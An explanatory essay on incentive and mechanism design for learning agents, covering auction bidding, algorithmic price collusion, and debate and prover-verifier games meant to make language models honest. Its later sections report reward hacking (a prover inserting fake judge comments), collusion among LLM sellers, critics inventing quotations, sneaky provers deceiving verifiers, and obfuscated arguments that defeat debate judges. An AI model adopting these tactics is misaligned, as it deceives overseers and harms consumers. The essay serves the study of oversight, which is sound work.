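Training a planner alongside other agents is slow because the agents must relearn whenever the rules change. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) avoids this relearning by using a network that already predicts a game's equilibrium from its payoffs. The training procedure can calculate how a small change in payments would change the predicted behavior, and adjust the payments accordingly. If a game has several equilibria, the network predicts the one in which behavior is most random.

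One of their examples is a father who wants his two children to set up a Christmas tree. He will see the tree but not who helped. The tree stands if both children help, but if only one does, it has an even chance of standing or burning down. He has to decide how much to pay each child for each result. Thoma and colleagues trained a single network to write such contracts for games with two to sixteen actions per player. Others set taxes that spread jobs across machines, or constructed games with a given equilibrium.

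Language models can also change the non-numerical parts of a system. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) uses a game in which ten agents share an orchard and a river. Each apple is worth 1 point, but apples grow only if the river is fairly clean, and an agent loses 1 point each time it uses a beam to clean the river. One language model writes a program that controls the agents, then revises it after seeing the results. Another, Claude Opus 4.6, edits the first model's instructions, feedback and tools, and keeps the changes that raise the score.

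With Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the programs, the agents' combined reward rose from an average of 1.93 points per step to 3.20. When the objective was the reward of the worst-off agent, that agent went from losing more than 80 points per game to gaining 290, and the combined reward was still 3.16. Claude added an explicit fairness rule, usually a rota for cleaning, in every run with this objective and in none where the objective was the combined reward.

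This is weaker evidence about incentives than it may seem, because the same program controls all ten agents and none of them can refuse its turn to clean. Gallego notes that the result solves a coordination problem and is not an equilibrium among self-interested agents.

### Designers that exploit their own tests

A program that searches for rules is an optimizer, so it can exploit its objective just as participants exploit the rules. Thoma and colleagues probably saw this happen. They used one network to write contracts and another to predict the resulting equilibria. Based on the predicted equilibria, the contracts raised the employer's average payoff by 0.25, and 79% of them did no harm. When the researchers recalculated the equilibria with an exact solver, the gain was only 0.05 and the share that did no harm was 52%. They suspect that the contract-writing network learned to exploit the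 predictor's errors. They propose to keep retraining the predictor on the games that the contract-writing network produces, but have not yet tried it.

Gallego guarded against a simpler exploit, tampering, by not letting Claude edit the game or the scoring code. This does not help if the score measures the wrong thing. In one comparison, a method that only rewrote the instructions sometimes produced agents that all cleaned and never ate. Each lost about 287 points, but they scored a perfect 1.00 on the standard measure of equality, so a designer that maximized equality alone would have had no reason to change them.

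The best safeguard is to test the rules in a way that the optimizer could not have learned. Thoma and colleagues did this with an exact solver, and Koster and colleagues did it with new groups of voters. Guo and colleagues could go further and check every possible bid, because truthfulness has an exact definition. But a solver can check whether a tax system is good only after someone has chosen a measure of welfare.

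### Simulated people

Rules that work for simulated participants may not work for real ones. In the first version of *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) reported that their planner's taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over Saez's formula in simulation. When people recruited online played for money, the two tax policies did about equally well on this trade-off, although the planner's did better on the measure weighted towards the poorest.

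To test the problem directly, Koster and colleagues trained a second mechanism on simulated players that maximized their own earnings instead of imitating people. Of 736 participants, 57.2% preferred the original mechanism. The second mechanism paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who formed a majority, but the richer player soon stopped contributing and everyone ended up with less. When all four players started with the same amount, people showed no clear preference between the two mechanisms.

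Imitating people is therefore a partial remedy, but it can only reproduce behavior that the recorded game allowed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the tax planner's advantage depends on people being unable to respond in ways the simulation doesn't include. Real taxpayers can hide income or move abroad, actions that are part of what Hurwicz called the true game.

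This objection applies less to a trainer than to a government, because the agents in the simulation are the real participants. But those agents keep changing as they learn, so taxes or levels that suit them today may not suit them after another million games.

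## Bidders that learn, 1997 to 2026

Participants who adjust by trial and error may settle in an equilibrium, settle somewhere else or never settle. Search engines faced this problem early, because advertisers could use programs that changed their bids all day.

### Bids that went in circles

In 1997 GoTo, later renamed Overture, began to auction the advertisements beside search results. Advertisers bid an amount per click for a keyword such as "Hawaii". Higher bids got higher positions, and each advertiser paid its own bid whenever someone clicked its ad. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2005) explain in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second Price Auction* that the format succeeded quickly because it was simple and cheap to enter. But the auction was unstable because advertisers could revise their bids at any moment.

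Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, give an example in which a click is worth 60 cents to one advertiser and 80 cents to another:

1. The first advertiser bids 60 cents, and the second takes the top position with 61.
2. The first cannot profitably beat that. It will get the second position whatever it bids, so it drops to the minimum of 5 cents.
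3. The second now needs only 6 cents to stay on top, so it drops too.
4. The first bids 7 cents, the second bids 8, and they climb by pennies until the second bids 61 again.

Overture offered a program that did this automatically. An advertiser entered the most it would pay, and the program raised the bid a cent at a time to win a better position, or lowered it when a smaller bid would keep its position. When two advertisers used such programs, a chart of their bids looked like the teeth of a saw. Edelman and Ostrovsky found this pattern for most keywords in Overture's data from June 2002 to June 2003.

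The advertiser that valued the top position most held it only about half the time. The search engine could also lose revenue. If there is only one position, and the price stays equally long at each step between 5 and 60 cents, the search engine earns an average of 32.5 cents per click, compared with 60 cents in a second-price auction with honest bids.

The evidence for an actual loss is mixed. Edelman and Ostrovsky took 1,000 leading keywords, treated each advertiser's highest bid of the week as its true value, and calculated what the general form of Vickrey's auction would have earned. Revenue would have been about 7% higher for keywords averaging at least ten bidders, but about a third lower across all 1,000. These estimates are lower bounds, since an advertiser may have valued a click at more than its highest bid.

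In February 2002 Google introduced a rule that charged each advertiser the bid of the one below it, plus a cent. Advertisers no longer had to keep trimming their bids to avoid overpaying, and Overture later switched to the same rule. But when several positions are for sale, an advertiser can sometimes gain by bidding less than a click is worth to it. Suppose the top position gets 200 clicks an hour and the second gets 180, and three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2. If they all bid those values, the first advertiser pays $4 per click and gains $1,200 an hour. If it bids $3 instead, it drops to the second position, pays $2 per click and gains $1,440.

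Bidders kept changing their bids often under the new rule. In spring 2005, Edelman and Ostrovsky checked the top advertisement for ten keywords on Google and Yahoo, which by then owned Overture, about every seven minutes. The median time before the top advertisement changed was 14 minutes on both. They could not see the bids, but a click's value to an advertiser is unlikely to change that often. Edelman and Ostrovsky considered letting advertisers revise their bids only a few times a day, but warned that this might make collusion easier.

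### Programs that learn from profits

Overture's program followed instructions that a person had written. A program that uses *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning, starts without a strategy. It keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from each action in each situation. Usually it takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes it picks one at random to learn more. It then updates the estimate for the action it took:

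new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate α determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ determines how much future profit counts. Suppose α is 0.1, δ is 0.95, and the old estimate and the best next estimate are both 10. After a profit of 2, the new estimate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (2 + 0.95 × 10), or 10.15.

A single Q-learning program in an unchanging environment is guaranteed to find the best policy if it explores enough. That guarantee doesn't hold when several programs learn at once, because each one's environment changes as the others learn.

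### Learning to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two of these programs set prices for competing products. Each product cost 1 to make. Two firms competing for a single round would each charge about 1.47 in equilibrium, and a monopolist owning both products would charge about 1.93. Each program chose among 15 prices and could see what both had charged in the previous period, so its table held 3,375 estimates, one for each of the 15 prices in each of 225 situations. The programs chose at random at first and experimented less and less over time. Nobody told them to collude, and they could communicate only through prices.

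Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the share of the possible gain from collusion that the firms obtained:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means full competition and 100% means full collusion. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, with 1,000 sessions for each, and the average gain ranged from 70% to 90%. In the combination they studied most closely, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

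High profits alone do not prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to discover that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until the programs had settled on their prices, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. Suppose both programs have settled at 1.78 and the researchers lower one program's price to 1.74. In the next period, the other program cuts its price by about 13%, to about 1.55. The first program, now free to choose again, also drops to about 1.55 instead of returning to 1.78. Both then raise their prices gradually, and in most cases they are back at the old level within five to seven periods.

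This price war made the first firm's forced cut unprofitable in over 95% of cases, typically lowering the firm's discounted profits by 3% or 4%. The programs had learned to punish price cuts, but only temporarily. Temporary punishment was useful because each program still experimented at random during training, and the first accidental cut would otherwise have started a permanent price war.

Two further tests support this reading. When the programs gave much less weight to future profits (a δ of 0.35), the profit gain fell to 16%. The gain was also small when they had no access to past prices and so could not punish a price cut. In about half the sessions of the main experiment, each program's strategy was an exact best response to the other's, and in the rest it was usually close. So the programs often reached an equilibrium, as theory says they could, but it was one of the collusive equilibria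 that repetition makes possible.

### The same learners in two auctions

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) found that the outcome can depend on the auction format even when the programs have no memory of earlier rounds. Two Q-learning programs bid repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each of them. Each could choose any of 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95, and learned only whether it had won and what it had earned. In a single first-price or second-price auction, the only equilibrium is for both to bid 0.95. The researchers ran each format 1,000 times, with a million auctions in each run. Revenue averaged 0.95 in the second-price auction and 0.24 in the first-price auction.

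The first-price result comes from the way the programs fall back to low bids after an experiment:

1. Both programs bid 0.30. Each wins half the time and earns an average of 0.35 per auction.
2. The first program happens to try 0.35. It wins every time and earns 0.65, so it switches to that bid.
3. The second program now always loses at 0.30. Its estimate for that bid falls, and it tries others until it also arrives at 0.35.
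4. Each again wins half the time, but now earns only 0.325. The first program's estimate for 0.30 dates from when that bid earned 0.35, so it soon looks better and the program returns to it. If the second program tries a lower bid at about the same time, both end up back at 0.30.

In a second-price auction, a program facing a rival that bids 0.30 earns 0.70 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95, so it has no incentive to lower its bid towards the rival's. The rival then has to try higher bids to win, and the two bids meet at a higher level than before. This continues until both reach 0.95.

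Banchio and Skrzypacz also tested other explanations. To check whether learners find dominant strategies more easily, they ran auctions in which the winner paid a weighted average of the two bids. The programs also bid competitively under rules close to second-price, even though only the pure second-price rule has a dominant strategy. They then limited the programs to trying neighboring bids, to check whether profitable bids are harder to find by chance in a first-price auction, where a program that jumps too high loses money compared with staying put. The results hardly changed. Programs that started at low bids stayed low in the first-price auction and climbed back up in the second-price one.

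The correction was to tell bidders after each auction the lowest bid that would have won. A program can then work out what every possible bid would have earned and update its whole table. In the fourth step above, it would calculate that 0.30 now earns nothing against a rival at 0.35, so the old estimate would quickly fall. With this change, the programs bid almost as high in the first-price auction as in the second-price one. Google gave bidders the same information in 2019, when it moved its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price rules.

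The FCC had done the opposite and hidden information from spectrum bidders, because those companies had used their rivals' bids to threaten one another. These programs instead use rivals' bids to see which profits they missed. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that revealing this information could still backfire, because bidders might switch to programs that remember recent bids and could use them to take turns winning.

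### Rewarding the firm that undercuts

An online marketplace can also set rules that change how much sellers earn by undercutting their rivals. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, tested two such rules on Q-learning sellers. The simpler one shows customers only the cheapest products. In theory, this pushes competing sellers' prices down to cost. But if sellers can keep colluding, they lower their prices only slightly, and customers lose more from having less choice than they gain from the lower prices.

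In the simulations with two sellers of fairly different products, showing everyone only one product lowered prices by 7% but left customers about 7% worse off by the economists' measure, which counts both price and variety. When the products were close substitutes, prices fell by 8% and customers were 35% better off.

The second rule weakens the threat that sustains collusion, which is that rivals will punish a seller for cutting its price. The cheapest seller gets all the customers and keeps them in later periods, as long as it does not raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a set cushion. Suppose each unit costs $4, 100 customers will each pay up to $10, and the cushion is $8. Two colluding sellers charge $10 and earn $300 each per period on average. If one cuts its price to $9.90, it wins all 100 customers and earns $590. It then charges $8 from the next period on. A rival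 would need a negative price to undercut this by more than $8, so nobody can punish the first seller, and it keeps earning $400 per period.

Since both sellers can do this, neither can trust the other to hold the price at $10. Johnson and colleagues proved that with a large enough cushion, the price falls to cost no matter how much the sellers value future profits. In their simulations, this rule lowered prices much more than the simple one, and customers were sometimes over 75% better off than with no rule. In the later, published version, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) also conclude that the larger gains may require rules that depend on past behavior and treat sellers unequally.

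A marketplace may not want to adopt such a rule. Johnson and colleagues found that the rule could raise or lower the marketplace's profits, depending on how it charges sellers, and *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) points out that a marketplace earning a commission on sales has an incentive to keep prices high. A trainer earns no commission, so it doesn't have this incentive. If two agents in training refuse to compete and one of them then starts, the trainer can protect it from retaliation.

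### Misinforming one's own agent

When people bid through learning agents, their one strategic choice is what to tell the agent before the auction begins. In 2022 the computer scientists Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan showed that a person may gain by misinforming their own agent, even in a second-price auction. They studied agents that minimize regret, which means that over time the agents do about as well as if they had always made the best single bid.

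Suppose an item is worth $10 to Anna and $9 to Ben, and their agents meet in thousands of second-price auctions. If both owners are honest, Anna's agent learns to win every time. Ben's agent then earns nothing from any of its bids, so it has no reason to settle on $9 and keeps bidding a mixture of amounts. Anna therefore pays less than $9 on average.

Ben can exploit this by telling his agent that the item is worth $20. His agent learns to win every time, and Anna's agent is now the one left with a mixture of bids below $10. If those bids average $7.50, Ben gains $1.50 per auction, whereas he would have gained nothing by reporting his true value. Vickrey's argument still holds for each auction alone, but Ben's instruction also changes what Anna's agent learns to bid.

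In a first-price auction, Kolumbus and Nisan found the reverse. The losing agent keeps bidding up to the value it was given, so the winner has to bid about that much. If Ben exaggerated, he would pay about $10 for an item worth $9 to him, so telling his own agent his true value is a dominant strategy. These agents learn from what every possible bid would have earned, which probably explains why they don't settle on the low bids that Banchio and Skrzypacz found.

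A trainer choosing a reward is in Ben's position, because the reward that makes an agent do best against other learners may not be the one that describes what the trainer wants.

### How much the simulations prove

Some economists have dismissed collusion by pricing programs as science fiction, partly because they think learning takes too long. In experiments by Calvano and colleagues, programs at the midpoint of the tested settings needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 2,300 years, and one that changed them every minute would need about 590 days. Few companies would let a program set random prices for that long. Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is an open issue, but note that they deliberately chose a slow method and that prices began to rise long before the programs settled.

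Another objection is that the results depend on how the programs are designed. The economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that Q-learning sellers compete prices down to cost if they update their estimates for every price at once, as better-informed bidders do in Banchio and Skrzypacz's auctions. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) links the low revenue of first-price auctions to particular versions of Q-learning in which all bidders use the same algorithm. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique of the pricing results, examines how the algorithm works and concludes that there is no immediate reason for alarm.

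Critics also question whether every high price is collusion. In 2008 the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found high prices among programs that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits, so they could not have been punishing one another. Calvano and colleagues agree that such results may show a failure to learn. Their test with a forced price cut answers the objection for their programs, but not for Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders, which also have no memory and could each earn more for a while by outbidding the other by one step. The auctioneer loses the same money either way, but the remedy differs. Better feedback helps learners that have missed an opportunity, while learners that punish one another may need a rule like Johnson and colleagues' cushion.

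*Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, a later paper by Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, reports that Q-learning programs can still learn to collude when they cannot observe one another perfectly. A low price, even one caused by weak demand, sets off a price war. Werner's *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) compared learning programs with people in the same market. With two firms, prices stayed level or rose as programs replaced people. With three, programs weakened competition only if most firms used one and the human sellers were inexperienced. Outside the laboratory, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu found that profit margins at German gas stations rose after the stations adopted pricing software, although such data cannot show what the software had learned.

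In simulation, 850,000 periods is a short run, so the slowness is little reassurance to someone who trains agents that way. The hide-and-seek agents played about 25 million games before they built their first shelter.

### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need such long training in the market, because the text they learned from already describes price wars. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods in a market much like Calvano and colleagues'. In each period, each model received past prices and profits and its own earlier notes. The researchers didn't tell the models to collude, but prices rose above the competitive level, and the models' written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the prompt mentioned that undercutting a rival usually brings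 in more sales.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a similar experiment with three to eight agents. All paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximize its own profit. When they could message one another privately, they started colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. After the researchers removed all direct channels, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using the public board where they listed their products.

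Anthropic treats the matching prices as collusion, but equal prices do not prove it. Sellers with the same costs would also charge equal prices under full competition, though those prices would be close to the wholesale price. Anthropic does not report how high the matching prices were, and it did not force one seller to cut its price to see whether the others would retaliate.

The agents may have found it easy to coordinate because they were alike. Anthropic notes that agents based on the same model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their part of a software project the same name. This similarity does not always lead to cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward. Self-play also trains agents against opponents that are similar to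 them.

### Mechanisms described in a prompt

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether market designers' tools would improve such behavior. They wrote 1,535 scenarios about risks from AI, such as two countries deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each scenario had the structure of a simple game with two players and two actions, and copies of the same model usually played both sides. Across 15 models, the players reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff 61% of the time, but only 47% of the time in prisoner's dilemmas.

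For six of the models, the researchers then added one of five mechanisms to the prompt: messages before the game, binding contracts, contracts with penalties, payments between players, or a mediator who privately recommends an action to each player. All five helped on average. Contracts raised the share of best outcomes by 3 percentage points from a baseline of 62%, and the mediator raised it by 31 points.

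Two of the mechanisms backfired in Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Contracts raised the share of crashes from 6% to 38%, and messages raised it to 26%. When a model learned that the other driver would swerve, it often decided to go straight, which is the best response. When both models do this, they crash. A mediator can avoid the problem by telling one driver to swerve and the other to go straight, because neither then gains by disobeying alone.

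A mediator's advice should not help in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is a dominant strategy. But the models must have cooperated in most of these games, because the games made up about a third of the scenarios and the models reached the best outcome 93% of the time overall. They evidently followed the recommendation even when it was against their interest in the game. Presentation also affected their choices. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models defected 91% of the time on average.

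The language-model experiments give a trainer limited evidence, because Fish and her colleagues, Anthropic, and Cobben and colleagues all placed finished models in a game. The Q-learning programs and Kolumbus and Nisan's agents learned their strategies from the profits they earned while playing. The models in the pricing experiments could respond to earlier rounds, but no training procedure changed them according to their profits. Cobben and colleagues' models made a single choice, and the penalties and payments existed only as text in the prompt. If a trainer rewarded those models for their own payoffs over thousands of prisoner's dilemmas, they would probably learn to ignore the mediator.

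## Games designed to make language models honest, 2018 to 2026

Other researchers have tried to design training games that make language models honest. This is difficult because somebody has to judge the model's answers. If people reward answers that look right to them, the model learns to write answers that look right, and on hard questions people can't tell whether those answers are correct.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed helping a judge who knows less than the model by having two copies of the model argue against each other. They hoped that telling the truth would be the best way to win, so that self-play would train honesty as it trains good moves in Go.

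### The rules of debate

A debate works as follows:

1. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. The judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. The winner gains what the loser loses.

After training, users only need the answer from the first step.

Suppose a judge asks two debaters where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice then objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of passports but can weigh the point once a debater has raised it. Irving and colleagues conjecture that in such debates it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", although they say that only experiments can show whether this holds for a given kind of question.

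They also showed how a short debate can settle a question that would take very long to check in full. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half where her count is wrong. They repeat this until a single number is left:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
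| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up and that 15 is not prime. For a range of a billion numbers, this takes about 30 rounds. More generally, Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, because Bob must always know which half contains the error.

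"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) first tested debate on images instead of words. Two agents tried to convince a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, which the agents chose. The program's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the agents could not lie about the color of a pixel, so the experiment provides little evidence about debates in which they can lie.

### A log of rule changes

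In 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported on trials in which people took all the roles. Two debaters argued about a tricky physics problem, one of them for a wrong answer. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. The researchers changed the rules each time they found a way for dishonesty to pay:

| Problem | New rule |
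|---|---|
| The dishonest debater dodged questions and steered away from weak points | Debaters state separate claims and objections. One disputed claim becomes the topic of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate |
| Each claim was true, but together they misled | Debaters can also dispute which answer the claims support |
| The dishonest debater changed the meaning of an earlier statement | Cross-examination |
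| A debater could repeat the same question forever | Choosing the next topic costs a small part of the debater's score |
| Overconfident probabilities won too often | A scoring rule replaces winning and losing |

Cross-examination works by saving a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, with three "from 1 to 5" and two "from 5 to 10". There are four, and she has counted 5 twice. Whichever count Bob disputes, she defends it by saying that 5 belongs to that range. With cross-examination, Bob can ask the saved copy where 5 belongs. The copy was saved before he disputed either count, so it can't adapt its answer to his choice. People can't be copied, so in the trials a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

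The scoring rule deals with claims that are only probably true. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and Bob says 98% while Alice says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever gave the higher probability to the outcome that turns out to be true, Alice wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score debaters by how much evidence the outcome provides for one over the other, which can be measured by the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. Alice then gains 0.02 points if the claim is true and loses 5.3 if it is false, so she loses about 0.09 points on average.

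### Errors that neither debater can find

One strategy still worked under all of these rules. Suppose Alice claims that an enormous number N is prime, when it is the product of two large primes, only one of which is below its square root. Bob knows the claim is false, because quick tests can show that a number has factors without finding them. Alice divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but Bob would have to factor N to know which, so he guesses. If he guesses wrong, he is disputing a true claim and will lose. If he guesses right, Alice divides that range in two and he has to guess again. His chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

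The game is almost the same as the one about counting primes, except that Bob can't calculate where the error is. Alice doesn't know either, and she doesn't need to. Barnes and Christiano, who use a similar example, call this an *obfuscated argument*. In their general method for constructing one, the dishonest debater picks a related claim that is about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong, argues that it is true and that it implies her answer, and then defends both statements in the same way.

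Barnes and Christiano built obfuscated arguments for all the physics problems they were studying, and these looked much like honest ones. A judge could perhaps learn to distrust the argument about N, which looks very different from an honest proof, but these were harder to tell apart. An honest argument can also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can always say that it must contain an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano had no fix for the resulting problem, which is that a judge who trusts long arguments until someone finds an error will accept false ones, and a judge who distrusts them will reject true ones.

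### Rules for debaters with limited computing power

In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided the problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* by having Alice write out every step of her argument. Bob points to a step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that one. They proved that an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with far more computing power. The judge needs to do very little, however long the argument is. When the argument involves chance, the proof requires that small errors in the probabilities do not change the conclusion much.

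The drawback is that the honest debater must be able to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. Experts often can't do this when they rely on experience, and a model that has learned from patterns in data may not be able to either.

The same three researchers returned to dividing up claims in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. Bob no longer has to find the error. In the example with N, he can say that the factor is as likely to be in one range as in the other. Alice can gain only if she knows which way his estimate is wrong, and she doesn't, because she doesn't know where the factor is.

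According to Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* (2026), the protocol guarantees that an honest prover expects to gain, and that a dishonest one expects to lose if the estimator's probabilities are accurate. This requires that the debaters can break the claim into pieces a judge can check, that the estimator plays its best response, and that the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion. Many long arguments are not stable. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 independent claims, lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99.9% lowers the probability of the conclusion to 37%. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) notes that the protocol gives no answer in such cases, so instability makes it less useful but does not produce false answers.

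### Training with a critic

The most detailed training experiment comes from Google DeepMind. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition mathematics. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model provides the reward.) Alice writes a solution, Bob writes a critique, and a weaker model judges whether Alice's final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times. If six votes are for Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25. A single model learns both roles, while the judge stays the same throughout. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, except in one run for comparison:

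| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees only Alice's solution | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge also sees Bob's critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy leveled off |

Without a critic, Alice learned to fool the judge by inserting comments written as if they came from the judge or from Bob. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

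The critic raised peak accuracy by only two percentage points, but that closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy didn't fall after the peak. When nobody knows the right answers, a trainer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic, Bob, also learned exploits. In early runs, Bob won almost every debate by writing long critiques that impressed the judge. The researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words and penalized longer ones, but Bob still used capital letters and quibbled over the wording of problems. In some runs they instructed him to confirm correct solutions, but he gained only when the judge rejected them, and by late in training he rarely conceded. Like other rules that remove an action, the word limit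 can also hinder honest critics, who may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

Additional runs gave some idea of when a critic helps. When the judge could not reason before answering, accuracy fell and Bob began inventing quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply to him recovered most of the lost accuracy. Using a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was either no better than using none or worse.

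In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that it mostly doesn't matter if Bob lies, because he is like a highly motivated defense attorney and the developers keep only Alice's first answer. But in this experiment Bob and Alice are the same network in two roles, so discarding Bob's critiques does not remove what the network learned by writing them. The experiment did not test whether Bob's habits appear in the network's other work. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try to win. Two copies of an already misaligned model could agree to fool the judge.

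Other training experiments have had mixed results. The first success came in 2024, when *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported that judges became more accurate when the debaters had trained by self-play. Kenton and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic fooled the judge with false objections. Guan and Hou trained small models to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages, and the models learned almost nothing. The estimator's guesses stayed close to 50% in the debate printed in the paper, and the prover's policy hardly changed. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn. That may be right, but they updated the prover only once every five rounds, or at most 20 times in 100 rounds. Their largest model had 8 billion parameters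 and took four days to complete 120 rounds. The experiment therefore can't show whether the protocol would fail with better models and more training.

### Who can judge a debate

These games depend on a judge who benefits from hearing both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing a single expert argue for one answer did not help them significantly. Weaker language models gained little from debate in most settings and sometimes became less accurate.

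Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that models can benefit from debate only if they are already capable enough. Their paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), points out that many earlier successes came from tests in which the debaters could quote a text the judge could not see. In those tests, debate supplies missing evidence, which is easier than helping a judge follow a difficult argument.

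These findings are compatible with the DeepMind result. A critic may add little to a judge's accuracy at first and still be useful later, once the model being trained has learned to exploit a judge that works alone. But a trainer who plans to replace human judges with a weaker model has to test that model first.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Another approach is to train the judge as well. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), by Kirchner and colleagues, uses three roles to train models on grade-school mathematics:

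- The *verifier*, a small model, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
- The *helpful prover* gets a high reward for a correct solution that convinces the verifier.
- The *sneaky prover* gets a high reward for a wrong solution that convinces the verifier.

The verifier then trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones that fooled it, and the cycle repeats. A helpful prover can't succeed just by sounding convincing, because the sneaky prover's solutions train the verifier to discount the features that make wrong answers convincing.

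During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. As training went on, people with little time to check solutions judged the helpful prover's work more accurately and the sneaky prover's work less accurately. The training therefore also produced a model that was better at deceiving people. A model trained only to get the right answer scored higher than the helpful prover, but its solutions were harder to check.

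The method needs problems with known answers, both to train the verifier and to reward the provers, whereas debate was meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.

### Reports from agents that can hide their abilities

Researchers designed debate and prover-verifier games for particular tasks. The theory that Bergemann and colleagues published in September 2026 covers AI agents in general, including those that hide their abilities. In its version of the revelation principle, the agent reports its abilities and preferences, receives a recommendation and then acts. The designer needs to consider only mechanisms in which the agent reports honestly, is able to follow the recommendation and wants to.

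As in the original proof, the new mechanism carries out the agent's old strategy on its behalf. The extra step is to check which lies are possible. An agent that lies about its abilities can only claim to be weaker than it is. It could also have sent the weaker agent's messages in the old mechanism, and if doing so had benefited it, the old strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

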